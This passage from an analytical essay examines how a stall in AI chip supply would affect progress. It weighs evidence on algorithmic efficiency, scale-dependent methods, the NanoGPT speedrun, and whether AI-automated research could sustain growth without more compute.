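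The effect of a stall in chips therefore depends mostly on whether algorithms slow down along with compute. The table starts from a four-month doubling at 4-fold growth and uses the slope of 0.45 to separate the direct effect of compute from everything else. The 1.9 in the second row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which reports that the hardware cost of leading systems grows 1.9-fold a year. If the price of compute stayed flat, spending that grew at that pace would increase compute 1.9-fold a year.

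| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time if algorithms slow with compute | Doubling time if algorithms keep their pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.9× | 9 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.35× | 18 months | 5.2 months |
| 1.2× | 30 months | 5.4 months |

The last column overstates the contribution of algorithms because it attributes the whole recent speed-up to them. Starting from seven months instead, the figures in the third row would be 32 months and 12 months. Either way, a developer whose algorithms keep improving independently of compute would barely notice the stall at first, while one whose algorithms depend on compute would see progress slow several-fold.

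### Do better algorithms need more chips?

Asterisk's article ended by considering a pessimistic scenario in which chips stop getting faster by 2030. It predicted that progress would then come from fine-tuned variants of existing models and from new architectures and algorithms, which might look like an "AI winter" or like an acceleration with less predictable causes. The article also shows how wrong a bound on compute can be. It calculated that slow memory might hold the growth of training compute to 3-fold between 2023 and 2030, and said GPT-5 would then arrive in 2040. Training compute on the 4.2-fold trend passes that limit in about a year, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

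Estimates of how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given ability are high but vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies 4.5-fold growth in training compute by a 3-fold gain from training algorithms and another 3-fold gain from improvements made after pretraining, such as tool use and better prompting. If both gains continued while training compute stayed constant, about 60% of the combined growth would remain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

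Whether methods that depend on scale would keep improving depends on how better algorithms raise ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats ability as a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. A better algorithm could raise the whole line, which helps small training runs as much as large ones, or make it steeper, which helps larger runs more. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that the line moves up without getting steeper.

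Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the curve relating training compute to performance has mostly become steeper. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small language models with and without the well-known improvements of those years. Multiplying the individual gains suggested a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network. Adding published estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

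The missing gains appeared in experiments that varied model size. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the curves to 2023 budgets gave 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data added a 3.7-fold gain. Both changes help more at larger scale, and together they make up 88% of the explained 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

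If that is right, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress is a side effect of growing budgets. A developer with a fixed budget would keep the transformer's advantage, but it would not grow. A method's advantage can also stop growing with budget when it is measured against an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM. For example, splitting a transformer into specialised parts gives a one-time gain of about 2-fold, whatever the budget. Gundlach and colleagues add that methods that depend on scale look unimpressive in small experiments, so developers short of compute might never discover them.

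However, the largest model in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating the curves across several orders of magnitude. The figure is also sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, which few researchers have studied. The experiments didn't cover training data, reinforcement learning or anything newer than 2023. Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, at a scale that has been small by frontier standards for years.

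Even in the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, algorithms keep improving on a fixed number of chips. If E is constant and β is 1 (an illustrative value), the algorithm stock A grows by the same amount every year. If A had been tripling each year when compute froze, it would be 6.5 times as large after five years and 12 times as large after ten. At a slope of 0.45, those gains would make tasks 2.3 and 3.1 times as long. The percentage growth rate falls each year, much as it does for the stock of chips when purchases are constant.

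The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that if investors cut back, the 5-fold yearly growth in training compute would slow substantially, and gains would depend more heavily on algorithms.

### Would scarcity change what researchers look for?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithms favoured large scale, but they suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because developers kept paying for huge training runs. Nobody had much reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed budget, and developers short of compute could not have tested ideas meant for a large one.

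In an extreme version of the pessimistic case, ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, so if T stops growing, ability can never exceed T². That ceiling would not apply if researchers facing a long compute shortage turned to algorithms designed for small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

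The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible, gives an idea of how much people can improve efficiency when they aim for it. The Decoder reported that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated from interviews that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of work on average, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole gain would have taken around 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work for one person. METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain.

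The contest suggests that methods can keep improving on a fixed compute budget, but it doesn't settle whether this holds for the largest models. Companies that spend billions of dollars on compute already have strong reasons to save it, and may be using many of the same tricks. Switching to small-scale research would also take time, and the resulting ideas might add less than those that come with larger runs. The argument from scarcity is plausible but has little direct evidence so far.

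### AI systems that speed up research

AI could also make up for missing compute by doing more of the research itself. Better models would find better algorithms, which would produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when that loop could speed up progress with no growth in compute or human labour. They find that it needs

return to research × ε × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. It is set to 1 because both have roughly tripled every year. The 6.5 is the gain in ECI points when algorithms improve by a factor of 2.72, which is assumed to equal the gain from the same increase in compute. The remaining term, ε, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The loop sustains itself if ε exceeds about 0.15, meaning that a model one point better makes research more than about 15%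 more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current value at about 9%. Engineers surveyed by Anthropic reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude's score had risen 16 points since the company introduced its coding agent. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and note that people do only part of the research work.

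Below the threshold, the loop magnifies progress from other sources but can't replace it. At 9%, each 1% of algorithmic progress from elsewhere would grow to about 2.3%. In a stall, experiments would also produce less progress for the loop to magnify.

The conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions, though. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as one estimate in the paper's literature survey suggests, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. If the productivity gain is 1.4-fold to 2-fold, as technical workers reported in a METR survey, the current value is only 2% to 4%, which is below either threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill also led the work modelling compute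 slowdowns.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that ε is rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for 2025 models. Both figures come from companies describing their own products, and neither measures how much research sped up overall.

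Independent tests have produced less impressive results. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a NanoGPT record from March 2026, and they made only small gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap savings early and that their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

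These results give reason to doubt that AI research could replace growth in compute over the next year or two. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, when a flat price would have its largest effect, because by then models would have improved for several more years while the stock of chips kept growing. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 8%.

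A shortage of chips would also limit AI researchers directly. They run on accelerators too, so a company with a fixed stock can add AI researchers only by running fewer experiments or serving fewer customers. How well research labour and compute can substitute for each other is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that tried to estimate this from past changes in wages and the price of compute, but its results were inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could find out by randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.
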